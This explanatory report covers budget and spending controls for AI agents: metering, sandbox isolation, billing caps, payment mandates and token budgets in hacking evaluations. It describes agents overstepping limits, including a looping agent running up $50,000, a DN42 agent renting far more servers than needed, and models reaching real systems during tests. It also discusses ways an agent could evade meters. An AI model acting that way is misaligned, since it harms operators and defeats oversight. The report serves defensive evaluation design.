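An agent that delegates work may not hand on more than its own budget, but it can choose how to divide it. Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10–15% in reserve and splitting the rest by the expected difficulty of each task:

b_j = (B − reserve) × w_j / (w_1 + w_2 + …)

Here b_j is the budget for helper j, and w_j is the weight of its task. If the parent has 100,000 tokens, keeps 10,000 and weights three tasks 3, 2 and 1, the helpers get 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000. If the first helper finishes after using 25,000, the other 20,000 return to the parent, which can give them to another helper. If the first helper delegates instead, its own helpers have to share the 45,000, so adding levels never raises the total above 100,000.

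Inspect applies the same idea through nested limits. A helper's tokens count against its own limit and every limit around it. For messages, Inspect checks only the innermost limit. When a helper that the parent calls as a tool reaches its own limit, the parent receives a message saying so and the run continues. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix, released on October 31, for agents running entirely inside the sandbox. When such an agent reaches its own limit, it now stops without ending the whole run.

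Agents can also draw on one shared balance, which avoids leaving tokens with a helper that doesn't need them. But suppose 1,000 tokens are left and two agents are each about to make a call that needs 800. Both check the balance at the same moment, find 1,000 and go ahead, and together they use 1,600. Each agent followed the rule, but both checked the balance before either call was deducted from it.

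A lock closes this gap by making the check and the reservation a single step that no other agent can interrupt. The first agent reserves 800 tokens, and the second finds only 200 left and has to stop.

Khan tested the problem with three agents and a shared budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. One call cost 23 units. Without a lock, all three agents made their calls and spent 69 units, in 30 runs out of 30. Three disciplined designs overspent in none of their 30 runs:

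- **Locked counter in Python**, a common language for agent software: one agent made its call, and the meter refused the other two.
- **Locked counter in Rust**, another programming language: the result was the same, although Khan used a shorter prompt that made each call cheaper.
- **Separate shares in Rust:** each agent got 20 units, but a call had to reserve 31, so the software refused all three. With a budget of 100 units, each agent had 33, and all three finished within the cap.

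The failed calls in the last design show a disadvantage of fixed shares. Each call needed more than any single agent's share, even though the total budget of 60 was large enough to cover one.

These runs were also nearly identical, so the 30-to-0 result shows how the error happens but doesn't measure how often it happens in practice. With a budget of 69 units or more, even the unlocked version would have stayed within its cap. Khan's own design is mainly useful for catching programmers' mistakes. The Rust compiler rejects a program if two agents hold the same budget or if an agent reuses a budget after dividing it. For a single agent, a four-line counter in Python worked just as well.

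Microsoft's engineers found a related bug in TokenOps. Two agents in separate processes each kept their own count, so a run with a $2 cap could have spent $4, and the system still passed every test. The engineers moved the count to one shared ledger. By default, each agent reads a local copy and updates the ledger just after its call, which is faster but briefly allows two agents to rely on the same balance. A stricter setting reads the shared ledger before every call.

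### Keeping the meter out of the agent's reach

A hard cap needs a meter that the agent cannot change. Even an agent that isn't hostile could damage the meter by accident while tidying files or repairing its own environment.

Inspect counts tokens on the host computer, even when the whole agent runs inside a container. A relay passes each of the agent's model requests to Inspect, which makes the call and records the tokens. By default, the keys for the model provider also stay on the host, so the agent cannot make an uncounted call unless the tester has left a key or another route to a model in the container. Requests from the agent's helpers go through the same relay. If the agent asks for a different model, it gets the one under test unless the tester has allowed the other.

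The record of tool use is less reliable when an agent runs its own commands instead of having Inspect run them. UK AISI warns that the record then depends on what the agent reports. A cap on tool calls is therefore more dependable when Inspect runs the agent's tools directly. The host's operating system enforces the processor and memory limits regardless of what the agent reports.

Some tools run outside the container. A model provider may search the web or run code on its own machines, where the container's limits of one processor and half a gigabyte of memory do not apply. Agents inside the sandbox can't use these tools in Inspect unless the tester grants them, but most of the ready-made agents in a companion package get web search by default.

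The container must also stay isolated from the host. By default, Inspect blocks containers from writing to the host's files, which may include the settings for later runs. For models that may try to bypass controls, UK AISI suggests a more strongly isolated container or, preferably, a virtual machine, which has its own operating system. It also warns against running such a model's agent in the same process as Inspect, where the agent and its tools would have access to the host's files and network.

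The testing software should check the budget for every model call. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) recommends wrapping the function that calls the model in code that checks the budget beforehand and records the use afterwards. Programmers then don't have to remember to add a check to each new feature. TokenOps also uses a wrapper, which applies fixed rules without asking a model because Microsoft did not want the system being limited to decide whether to stop itself.

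Ordinary faults can also reset a meter. Docker's tool keeps its counts in memory, so if its server restarts, a resumed conversation gets a fresh allowance. A tester who needs to keep the total across restarts has to store it on disk, outside the container.

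## Spending limits for agents that use real money

Money differs from tokens or fuel because an agent can exchange it for other resources. At the UK AI Security Institute's sample price of $10 per million written tokens, $100 buys 10 million tokens. It also buys about 46 hours on a large rented server at $2.15 an hour, or five hours of work from a person who charges $20. A cap of M dollars limits all these purchases together:

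p_1 × q_1 + p_2 × q_2 + … ≤ M

An agent with a spending limit of M can buy at most M/p of any one resource, where p is that resource's price. Buying more of one resource leaves less money for the others.

A spending cap has no effect on resources that are free or that someone else pays for. Woollacott (2026), in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, describes how attackers stole an API key, a code that lets software use an online service, from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The theft happened in March. The attackers used $600,000 worth of credits, and nobody noticed for weeks. METR was not paying for those credits, so a cap on its own spending would not have stopped them. An agent that found such a key could spend the same way.

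An agent can run up debts beyond a card's limit because many cloud providers bill customers after they have used the service. If an operator registers a card with a $100 limit and the agent rents $5,000 worth of servers, the bank may decline the charge, but the operator still owes $5,000.

### Alerts, hard limits, prepaid balances and refills

A billing alert sends a message when spending passes a threshold. It is a soft cap, even if it is labeled a budget in the settings. Google Cloud's documentation warns that setting a budget does not cap spending. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers attach automatic actions to a budget, such as stopping servers. But AWS's cost data can be up to 24 hours old, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), so those actions may start long after the agent has spent the money.

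A monthly hard limit makes the provider refuse further requests once the month's total reaches the cap. Its accuracy depends on how quickly the provider updates that total. If an agent spends r dollars a minute and the provider's figures are d minutes old, the final bill can reach

cap + r × d

With a prepaid balance, the customer buys credit in advance and the service stops when the credit runs out. Even then, spending can slightly exceed the balance. According to OpenAI's help page on prepaid billing, the company may not cut off access immediately, and it deducts any excess from the customer's next purchase.

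Automatic refill buys more credit whenever the balance runs low. This is convenient for a business that must avoid interruptions, but it removes the protection of a prepaid balance unless the customer also caps the refills.

A limit on spending per minute slows a runaway agent but doesn't cap its total spending. Providers more often limit tokens or requests than dollars, so customers have to convert those limits into dollars themselves. At $10 per million output tokens, a quota of a million tokens a minute allows $10 of spending a minute, or $14,400 a day.

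Subscriptions often combine a short limit with a longer one. In the forum post *5.6 Custom agent profile + model selector not functioning*, a user of OpenAI's coding agent Codex reports telling the agent which models its helpers should use, but they all ran on the main agent's model at high effort. A couple of hours later, the user had reached the subscription's five-hour limit, and the weekly allowance had fallen from 100% to 69%. The five-hour limit preserved most of the weekly allowance even though the user's instructions had failed.

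Customers can also be wrong about which kind of limit they have. *Everyone is navigating AI security in real time* (2026) reports that Isuru Fonseka, a developer in Sydney, woke up to charges of about A$17,000 after someone misused a compromised Google account. Fonseka had believed the account had a $250 spending cap. In another case in the article, attackers with a stolen key spent $10,138 in roughly 30 minutes. At that rate, a $250 cap would need to take effect within about 45 seconds to hold.

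### A $50,000 loop

An agent can spend even faster without any attacker. Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, covers *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report on AI security from Mandiant, Google Cloud's security company. Churchill (2026) gives the details of the $50,000 bill in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

A financial-services company assigned an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts. When the agent reached a corrupted empty value, the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the problem and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000. Mandiant has not named the company, so outsiders cannot easily verify the incident.

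Churchill thinks the agent needed a spending ceiling that the software checks before each paid call. Churchill's company, which runs agents, recommends both a total budget and a cap on calls per minute. The arithmetic supports this, since the agent was spending at least $833 a minute, or about $3.33 per call. The table shows what different controls would have allowed at that rate, assuming the loop ran for an hour unless stopped.

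| Control | Setting | Total spent |
|---|---|---:|
| Prompt alert | Warning at $1,000, and a person stops the agent 15 minutes later | $13,500 |
| Late alert | Warning at $1,000, sent a day late | $50,000 |
| Monthly hard limit | $1,000, enforced ten minutes late | $9,300 |
| Prepaid balance | $1,000, checked before every call | $1,000 |
| Automatic refill | $1,000, refilled whenever it runs out | $50,000 |
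| Capped refill | $1,000, plus at most $2,000 of refills a month | $3,000 |
| Rate limit | $50 a minute | $3,000 |

The rate limit does well here only because the loop lasts an hour. Over a ten-hour night it would allow $30,000 of spending, so it works best alongside a prepaid balance. As with tokens, the check before each call has to reserve the most the call could cost.

A spending cap would not have prevented all the damage, because a $1,000 balance would still have paid for about 300 calls. The agent could write directly to the company's billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions while it was stuck. Churchill recommends that such an agent only propose corrections, which a person or a second check would then apply.

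### The DN42 scan

DN42 is a hobby network on which people practise running the kind of equipment that connects the internet. Lan Tian (2026) reports in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* that on May 9, 2026, an AI agent asked the network's administrators for help joining. The agent wrote that its operator wanted an index of the network. The operator had given the agent an AWS key that would expire the following week.

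According to InfoQ, the agent selected five servers with 48 processors each for the job, along with other cloud services. It then applied its setup template repeatedly, which created duplicates of the whole setup. People on DN42 estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

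The large servers the agent chose account for only a small part of the cost. AWS's list price for that type is about $2.15 an hour, so five would cost about $260 a day. Even if they had run for the four days between the agent's first message and Lan Tian's post, they would have cost about $1,030. The rest must have come from the duplicates, data traffic and other services.

The key had a time limit but no limit on spending or on the servers the agent could rent. If the agent spent the money over 24 hours, it averaged $272 an hour. At that rate, it could have spent about $45,700 in a week before the key expired.

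An AWS budget would probably have made little difference. At $272 an hour, the agent would have passed a $100 budget after 22 minutes. If the cost data was 24 hours old, the agent could have spent another $6,500 before AWS reacted, and the warning would have arrived at about the same time as the card charge. The same delay affected a three-person agency, whose AWS bill was normally $10 to $15 a month, when attackers stole its keys and ran up $14,000 in a day.

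A limit on what the agent may rent works sooner, because AWS checks it when the agent makes the request. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends blocking expensive types of server. That would have stopped this agent's first request, but a rule on size alone would let a looping agent rent hundreds of small servers. AWS also has quotas on how many processors a customer can run at once. A quota of eight processors would limit server rental to about 36 cents an hour, or $8.60 a day, at the price of the DN42 servers. Data traffic and other services would need their own limits.

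Operators can also set alerts on actions instead of costs. AWS records a request for a new server within minutes, although the charge may not appear in the billing data until the next day. Someone still has to read the alert, but that person would have had most of the day to stop the DN42 agent.

### Payment mandates

An agent that shops with many merchants needs a limit that each merchant or payment company can check. In 2025 several companies published protocols for this purpose. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. A Cart Mandate covers a basket of goods that the user has seen, while an Intent Mandate lets the agent buy something later without the user present.

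The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, gives the merchant a restricted payment token instead of the user's card details. This token is a code that authorises a payment, unrelated to the tokens a language model reads. The third protocol, x402, comes from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and lets software pay for individual web requests, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar. The table describes the protocols as their developers published them in 2025.

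| Authorisation | Amount | Purpose | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 Cart Mandate | Exact total | Listed goods from one merchant | Time at which the offer ends |
| AP2 Intent Mandate | Part of a written description | The description, with optional lists of merchants and products | Date and time |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol token | Maximum, as a number | One checkout with one merchant | Date and time |
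| x402 payment | Exact sum | One recipient | Short period in which the signature is valid |

How a limit is recorded affects how reliably software can enforce it. Suppose a user authorises an agent to buy "running shoes, size 9, for under $120" by Friday. In the first release of AP2, the Intent Mandate had a separate field for the expiry, so a simple program could reject a purchase on Saturday. It had no separate field for a maximum price, so the $120 limit was part of the description, which other software, perhaps a language model, had to interpret. The Agentic Commerce Protocol stores the maximum as a number, so a payment company can refuse a $121 charge without interpreting any text.

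Limits on the purpose of a purchase are harder to enforce than limits on its amount or an expiry date. A merchant can confirm that a product code is on the user's list, but not that the shoes will fit a user who asked for "comfortable" ones. The merchant is still responsible for delivering the goods and handling returns. If it sends the wrong shoes, the signed mandate helps show what the user authorised, but someone still has to settle the dispute.

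The wallet, the software that stores the user's payment credentials, has to track total spending and cap it. This matters most with x402, because the protocol checks each payment separately and the number of payments can be very large. An agent stuck in a loop could make 15,000 one-cent payments, each with a valid signature, and spend $150.

The user also has to trust the wallet to display the terms correctly and protect the signing key. If the agent can use that key freely, it can authorise a new payment whenever the last mandate runs out, so the cap restricts only the merchant.

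### Project Vend

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs tested how an agent handles money. For about a month in spring 2025, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices and answered customers' messages. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and acted as the wholesaler, so the model's orders went through people before reaching suppliers.

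The model's instructions included a starting balance and a warning that it would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. Its net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800 during the month. The largest drop came when it bought a batch of metal cubes, which had become a joke among the staff, and sold them for less than they cost. Customers also persuaded it to give discounts, and it gave some items away.

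A spending cap does not count losses from selling below cost, because a discount is not a purchase. Suppose an agent with $1,000 buys cubes at $60 each, sells them all at $40 and spends the proceeds on more cubes. It has $667 after the first round of sales and $444 after the second. If it can buy fractions of a cube and keeps going, its total spending will approach $3,000, because it also spends its income from sales. It cannot lose more than its initial $1,000 unless it can borrow.

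Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025, with newer models and shops in more cities. The shopkeeper now had better records of what its stock had cost, and a second agent acted as its manager. The business rarely lost money in a week anymore. Anthropic attributed much of this to procedures, such as making the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. The manager was less useful as a financial control, since it agreed to the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused.

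The Wall Street Journal tried a version of the system in its newsroom the same year. The agent started with $1,000 and could place orders of up to $80 without approval. Journalists persuaded it to cut its prices to zero, and it gave away a PlayStation 5 it had bought for the shop. The business ended up more than $1,000 in debt. The order limit could not have prevented this because it did not restrict the agent's prices or its total spending, and 13 orders of $80 cost $1,040. A fixed rule in the sales software that rejected any price below cost would have stopped the giveaways even when customers had persuaded the agent to agree to them.

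## Fixed budgets in cyber ranges and hacking competitions

To measure how well an agent can hack, testers usually give it a fixed budget and have it break into computers in a cyber range. A typical range has virtual machines that imitate a company's network, plus one machine from which the agent works. The agent may attack anything inside the range, which should have no route to outside computers.

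The model normally runs on its provider's servers, so even a range otherwise cut off from the internet needs one connection to the outside. If that connection runs through a relay that counts tokens, the testers can enforce the budget and the isolation at the same point.

Isolation provides most of the safety in a cyber range. Suppose an agent has $1,000 for model calls. While the isolation holds, the agent can spend all of it on attacks and at worst wreck a copy of a network, which the testers can restore. But an agent that escapes may need only a few dollars to damage a real system. A smaller budget gives the agent less time to find a way out, but doesn't protect real systems once it has escaped.

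Isolation does fail. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly using basic methods.

### DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016, DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven automated systems attacked and defended software without human help. Each system had its own computer with more than 1,000 processor cores and no connection to outside networks. The final was over within a day. The hardware fixed each system's computing budget, so the organisers did not need to meter usage.

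The contest's programs were also isolated because they ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA had made for the contest. An attack that worked on one of them would not have worked on an ordinary computer outside the contest.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, gave up that second protection. Its systems had to find and repair flaws in real open-source software. Organisers had added most of these flaws by hand. In the 2024 semifinal, each system had four hours and $100 of model calls per challenge, and ran in a tightly restricted sandbox. Seven of the 42 teams advanced to the final.

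In the much larger final, systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, according to *SoK*, a study of the competition (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 in model credits. The credits averaged about $1,000 for each of the 48 scored challenges, ten times the semifinal allowance, but a system could spend less on an easy program and more on a hard one.

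The leading teams stayed well within both limits. Team Atlanta, which won, spent about $74,000 on cloud computing and $29,000 on models. Trail of Bits, in second place, spent about $40,000 in total, and Theori, in third, spent about $32,000. Team Atlanta scored about 1.8 times as many points as Trail of Bits but spent about 2.6 times as much.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) included rules to keep teams from using resources that the budgets did not count. During the scored round, a system could reach only the competition's own servers, approved commercial models, and whatever it needed to build and run the programs under test. Teams could not use anyone else's computers or private online services without approval. They also lost access to their own cloud accounts when the round opened, which kept people from helping the systems.

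The guide called any attempt to get around the network restrictions "phoning home" and treated it as malicious and grounds for disqualification. Teams could not spend the sponsors' credits on unrelated work or use another competitor's resources. Tampering with the competition's infrastructure also meant disqualification.

Work done before the round was harder to control. Each team had another $100,000 of cloud computing for development and could train its own models in advance. A team could therefore do some of the work early, so that it didn't count against the round's budget. DARPA required advance approval of these models and access to their training data. It also discouraged models that worked like lookup tables, matching known programs to known flaws.

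### How the organisers enforced the budgets

The guide's stated penalty for exceeding either spending limit was that a system's later submissions would not count towards its score. This removed the incentive to overspend but did not prevent it. An agent that ignored its score or was stuck in a loop could have kept running up charges until someone intervened.

DARPA calculated each team's model spending from usage records sent by the team's own system. The system therefore had some control over how its spending was measured, but the organisers supplied the models' API keys and audited the results, so they could compare the records with the providers' bills.

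Submissions needed a separate control, because sending a wrong answer costs almost nothing. Without one, a system could have submitted thousands of guesses while barely touching its budget. DARPA multiplied each challenge score by

M = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of submissions that were accurate. A system that is right 90% of the time loses almost nothing. At 50% it loses about 6% of its score, and at 10% it loses about 66%. The formula puts a price on bad guesses but leaves their number unlimited, much as an impact penalty does with side effects. Time had a price too. According to Zhang and colleagues, a submission just before a challenge's deadline earned half the points of an immediate one.

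### Fairness, cost or safety

The budgets were mainly meant to make the competition fair and its cost predictable. DARPA gave every team the same amounts and charged model use at the providers' public prices, so a team could not win simply by having a richer sponsor. With seven teams at $135,000 each, the organisers knew that the teams could spend at most $945,000, provided that someone stopped any system that went over its budget.

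The budget figures do not seem to have had a safety purpose. Nothing suggests that raising a system's budget from $135,000 to $200,000 would have made it dangerous. The network rules did more to protect outsiders, although they also kept the competition fair, since a system that could borrow computers elsewhere would have had an advantage.

Neither control dealt with what the systems learned. DARPA announced that the systems had found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. A flaw found in the Cyber Grand Challenge would have been useless outside the contest, but these were in software that people used, so an attacker could have exploited them even if the test environment had stayed sealed. The safeguard was to report the flaws to the software's maintainers. A smaller budget would only have reduced the number of flaws there were to report.

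### The UK institute's first two ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds ranges to measure how far a model can get in an attack on a whole network. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers two of them. One simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert an estimated 14 hours. The other simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The researchers ran seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, with budgets from 10 million to 100 million tokens.

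Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the person running the test needed no special technical skill to achieve this. At the institute's sample token prices, the smaller budget would cost between $20 and $100, and the larger between $200 and $1,000.

The number of steps completed rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the budget:

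S = a + b log₁₀(T)

Here S is the average number of steps, T is the number of tokens, and a and b depend on the model. Suppose a model averages 10 steps at 10 million tokens and 15.9 at 100 million, a gain of 59%. Then b is 5.9, and each doubling of the budget adds about 1.8 steps, whether from 10 million to 20 million or from 50 million to 100 million.

A token cap is a weak way to limit what an attacker can do. Cutting one model's budget by 90% reduces the number of steps by only 37%. The researchers saw no sign of the improvement levelling off at 100 million tokens, so even their largest budget does not show the most these models could do. Models also score higher on many other benchmarks when given larger budgets.

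Newer models made a bigger difference than larger budgets. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, averaged 1.7 steps on the corporate network, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8. The same cap allowed nearly six times as much progress after 18 months. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, equivalent to about six hours of an expert's work.

The industrial range was much harder. The most recent of the seven models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three. A tester who saw only those results might have concluded that a budget of 100 million tokens was safe for that kind of target.

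That conclusion would have been out of date by April 2026, when AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the corporate range, called The Last Ones. AISI later found that a newer version of the same model completed that range in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. A tester who sets a cap by a model's name could therefore miss a large change in its ability, because the provider can keep training a model without renaming it.

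### Zero Energy

Both of those ranges were relatively easy targets. The Last Ones was small and weakly defended, and the institute had deliberately left a way in. Its next major range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), security specialists reviewed the design, and nobody deliberately left a way in. The range took five months to design, build and secure.

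The institute tested three OpenAI models and published the results on December 1, 2026. The table's figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Runs solved | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

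GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage. An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so we can be 95% confident that its success rate under the same conditions is at least 78%.

Those conditions matter a great deal. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking, so the results do not describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several others:

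- The range had automatic security controls, but no security team watching for an attack and responding to it.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started with a foothold inside the network.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This left fewer ways in but also less to search through.
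- The models had no internet access at any point.

The missing defenders and the head start probably let the models complete the attack with a smaller budget than they would need against a similar real company. The lack of internet access may have increased the budget they needed, since they could not look anything up. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range, which should show how much the setup error helped.

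Other evidence suggests caution about well-defended targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. It averaged 52% on tests of evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular and the institute may not mean the same thing by "hardened", but the evasion result is a good reason not to assume that Zero Energy would have had the same result with defenders present. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also argues that such evaluations should include active defenders.

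### When a break-in costs less than the test

A cap can keep an attack out of reach only if it is lower than what the attack costs. The testers' budget had been low enough to keep GPT-5.6 Sol from succeeding on Zero Energy, although Thesis9 notes that the model might have succeeded with more time or tokens. With GPT-6.2 Astra, a cap of $168 per run would have stopped only about half the runs, and stopping the fastest would have required a cap below $50. DARPA allowed $100 of model calls for a single semifinal challenge, which would have paid for that fastest run twice.

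A cap below $50 is possible, but it would also stop much of the work people use such an agent for. One finalist's $50,000 of model credits in the AI Cyber Challenge would pay for almost 300 successful attacks at Zero Energy's median cost. The budget a tester needs to measure a strong model's ability is now more than enough for the model to compromise a network like this one.

Limits on the rate of spending would not have helped either. Dividing the median cost by the median time gives about $11 an hour for GPT-6.2 Astra and $10 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model cost less in total mainly because it finished sooner. A runaway loop can cost hundreds of dollars a minute, so an alarm set to catch one would not go off during an attack at these hourly rates.

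A cap on each run can also fail when several runs share a target. RAND observed one model building on a different model's progress, which saved it time and money. Suppose a break-in costs $168 and the testers allow $60 per run. If they don't reset the range between runs, three agents might complete the attack together without any of them exceeding its limit. The testers can prevent this by restoring the range after each run or by capping total spending across all runs on it.

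Real attackers may pay more than $168, because that figure covers only model use in a simulation. It excludes the cost of building the test and of attacks that fail against an alert security team. But even if a comparable real attack cost ten times as much, the total of $1,680 would be only about a quarter of what the DN42 agent spent by accident in a day.

Attackers do not have to accept a tester's cap or buy from the most careful provider. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in November 2026 that AI was making attackers faster and reducing their costs. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed this largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of model access. The agency also said the weaknesses these attackers exploited were not new, so ordinary security measures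 still protect against many such attacks.

A spending cap limits how many attacks an agent can make during a test. At $168 per attack, a $1,000 budget pays for five. But if a fault in the isolation let the agent reach a hospital or a power company, even one attack might do unacceptable harm.

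## How a cap changes what a test shows

A token or spending cap applies only during the test. If an agent fails to break into a test network with $50, its developer may release it to customers who can spend $5,000. The cap kept the test cheap and perhaps made it safer, but it also meant the agent was never tested with a budget that might have let it succeed. Missile testers face the same conflict, since the Athena rocket could not have imitated a warhead's speed with less fuel.

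The conflict is most serious in tests for dangerous abilities, because failure is the reassuring result in those tests. An agent that fails under a cap may lack the ability or may have run out of budget, and the score alone doesn't show which.

### Capability curves

A capability curve is an agent's score as a function of its budget. For tasks that an agent either solves or fails, it is

S(t) = n(t) / N

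The score under a cap of t tokens is n(t)/N, where N is the number of runs and n(t) is the number that reached a correct solution within t tokens. Suppose an agent makes five runs. Four succeed, after 0.5, 2, 6 and 30 million tokens, and the fifth never does. The score is 40% with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, 60% with a cap of 10 million, and 80% with a cap of 50 million.

An agent's score cannot fall as its token budget grows, because a run that succeeded after 2 million tokens still counts as a success at 50 million. The score at a cap is therefore a lower bound on the score at any larger budget. If the score is still rising at the cap, the agent would do better with more tokens, but the capped test doesn't show how much better.

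To decide whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measure its rise over the last doubling of the budget:

g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The growth rate, g, is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 counts as flat. An agent that scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 63% at 10 million has a g of about 10, so its curve is still rising steeply. The threshold is strict, since a flat curve can gain at most 0.3 points in the last doubling of tokens. Two successes during that doubling are enough to exceed this limit with 500 runs, and one is enough with 60.

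These curves also count a run as solved if the agent finds the right answer and later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The curves are therefore a better guide to what an agent can reach than to what an ordinary user would get.

### The UK institute's study

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested up to 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. They ran six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. For two sets of hacking tasks, they reused AISI's earlier results from an overlapping group of ten models. The caps ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens per run.

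A larger budget helps only if the agent can keep working. When a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary. In the five main benchmarks, an agent could submit up to 999 answers, and in half the runs it learned whether each was correct. A run ended early if the agent gave three equivalent answers in a row.

The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the top of the range that published tests usually allow.

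| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Cap in the study, tokens | Gain, points | Models still improving at the cap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly newer ones |
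| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Some |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |

The small gains in software partly reflect where the comparison starts. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Most of that gain comes before the table's starting budgets of 7.3 million and 16 million tokens. The FrontierMath result is less certain than the others because the team used only 12 of its problems.

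On AISI's 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. AISI reports that models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks, which would be about six of the 71, only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. A test for dangerous abilities is largely meant to find such late successes, even if there are few of them.

HealthBench is the exception, with all six models levelling off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack. Agents giving medical advice on HealthBench had no comparable check. When agents got no feedback, every HealthBench run ended because the agent was repeating itself, while the token cap ended about a third of TerminalBench runs.

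Even on HealthBench, the levelling off applies only to a single long run. McFadyen and colleagues also divided the 10 million tokens among ten separate attempts and counted the best one. With the median score as the pass mark, this raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. The gain is useful only if someone can recognise the best of the ten answers, but a tester who finds that longer runs don't help should still check whether repeated attempts do.

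Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. They solved a wider range of tasks on all six benchmarks the team analysed this way, solved them more consistently on five, and used fewer tokens per solution on four. These are averages, and AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks. Still, a small cap will tend to hide more of a new model's ability than of an old one's.

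### Time horizons

AISI also uses its hacking tasks to estimate time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long an expert would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated horizon of the most capable models rose from about 2 hours to 14.

A small cap lowers this measure because longer tasks need more tokens. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve a task rose with the time humans took to do it. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. On one of AISI's cyber ranges, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

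The budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, it would double every 2.9 months at the larger one, growing about 17-fold in a year instead of 6-fold. A government that planned its cyber defences from the slower trend could have them ready much too late.

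The exact figures are uncertain. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more, so the 14-hour horizon seems to be an extrapolation. The direction of the effect is much better supported, since every model's success on the hacking tasks rose with budget.

AISI deliberately caps this measure at 2.5 million tokens, and acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. Using the same budget each time makes results comparable across years. The cap also keeps the tasks difficult enough to measure, because without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The tasks may soon be too easy even with the cap, since Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens.

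### How a dollar cap loosens

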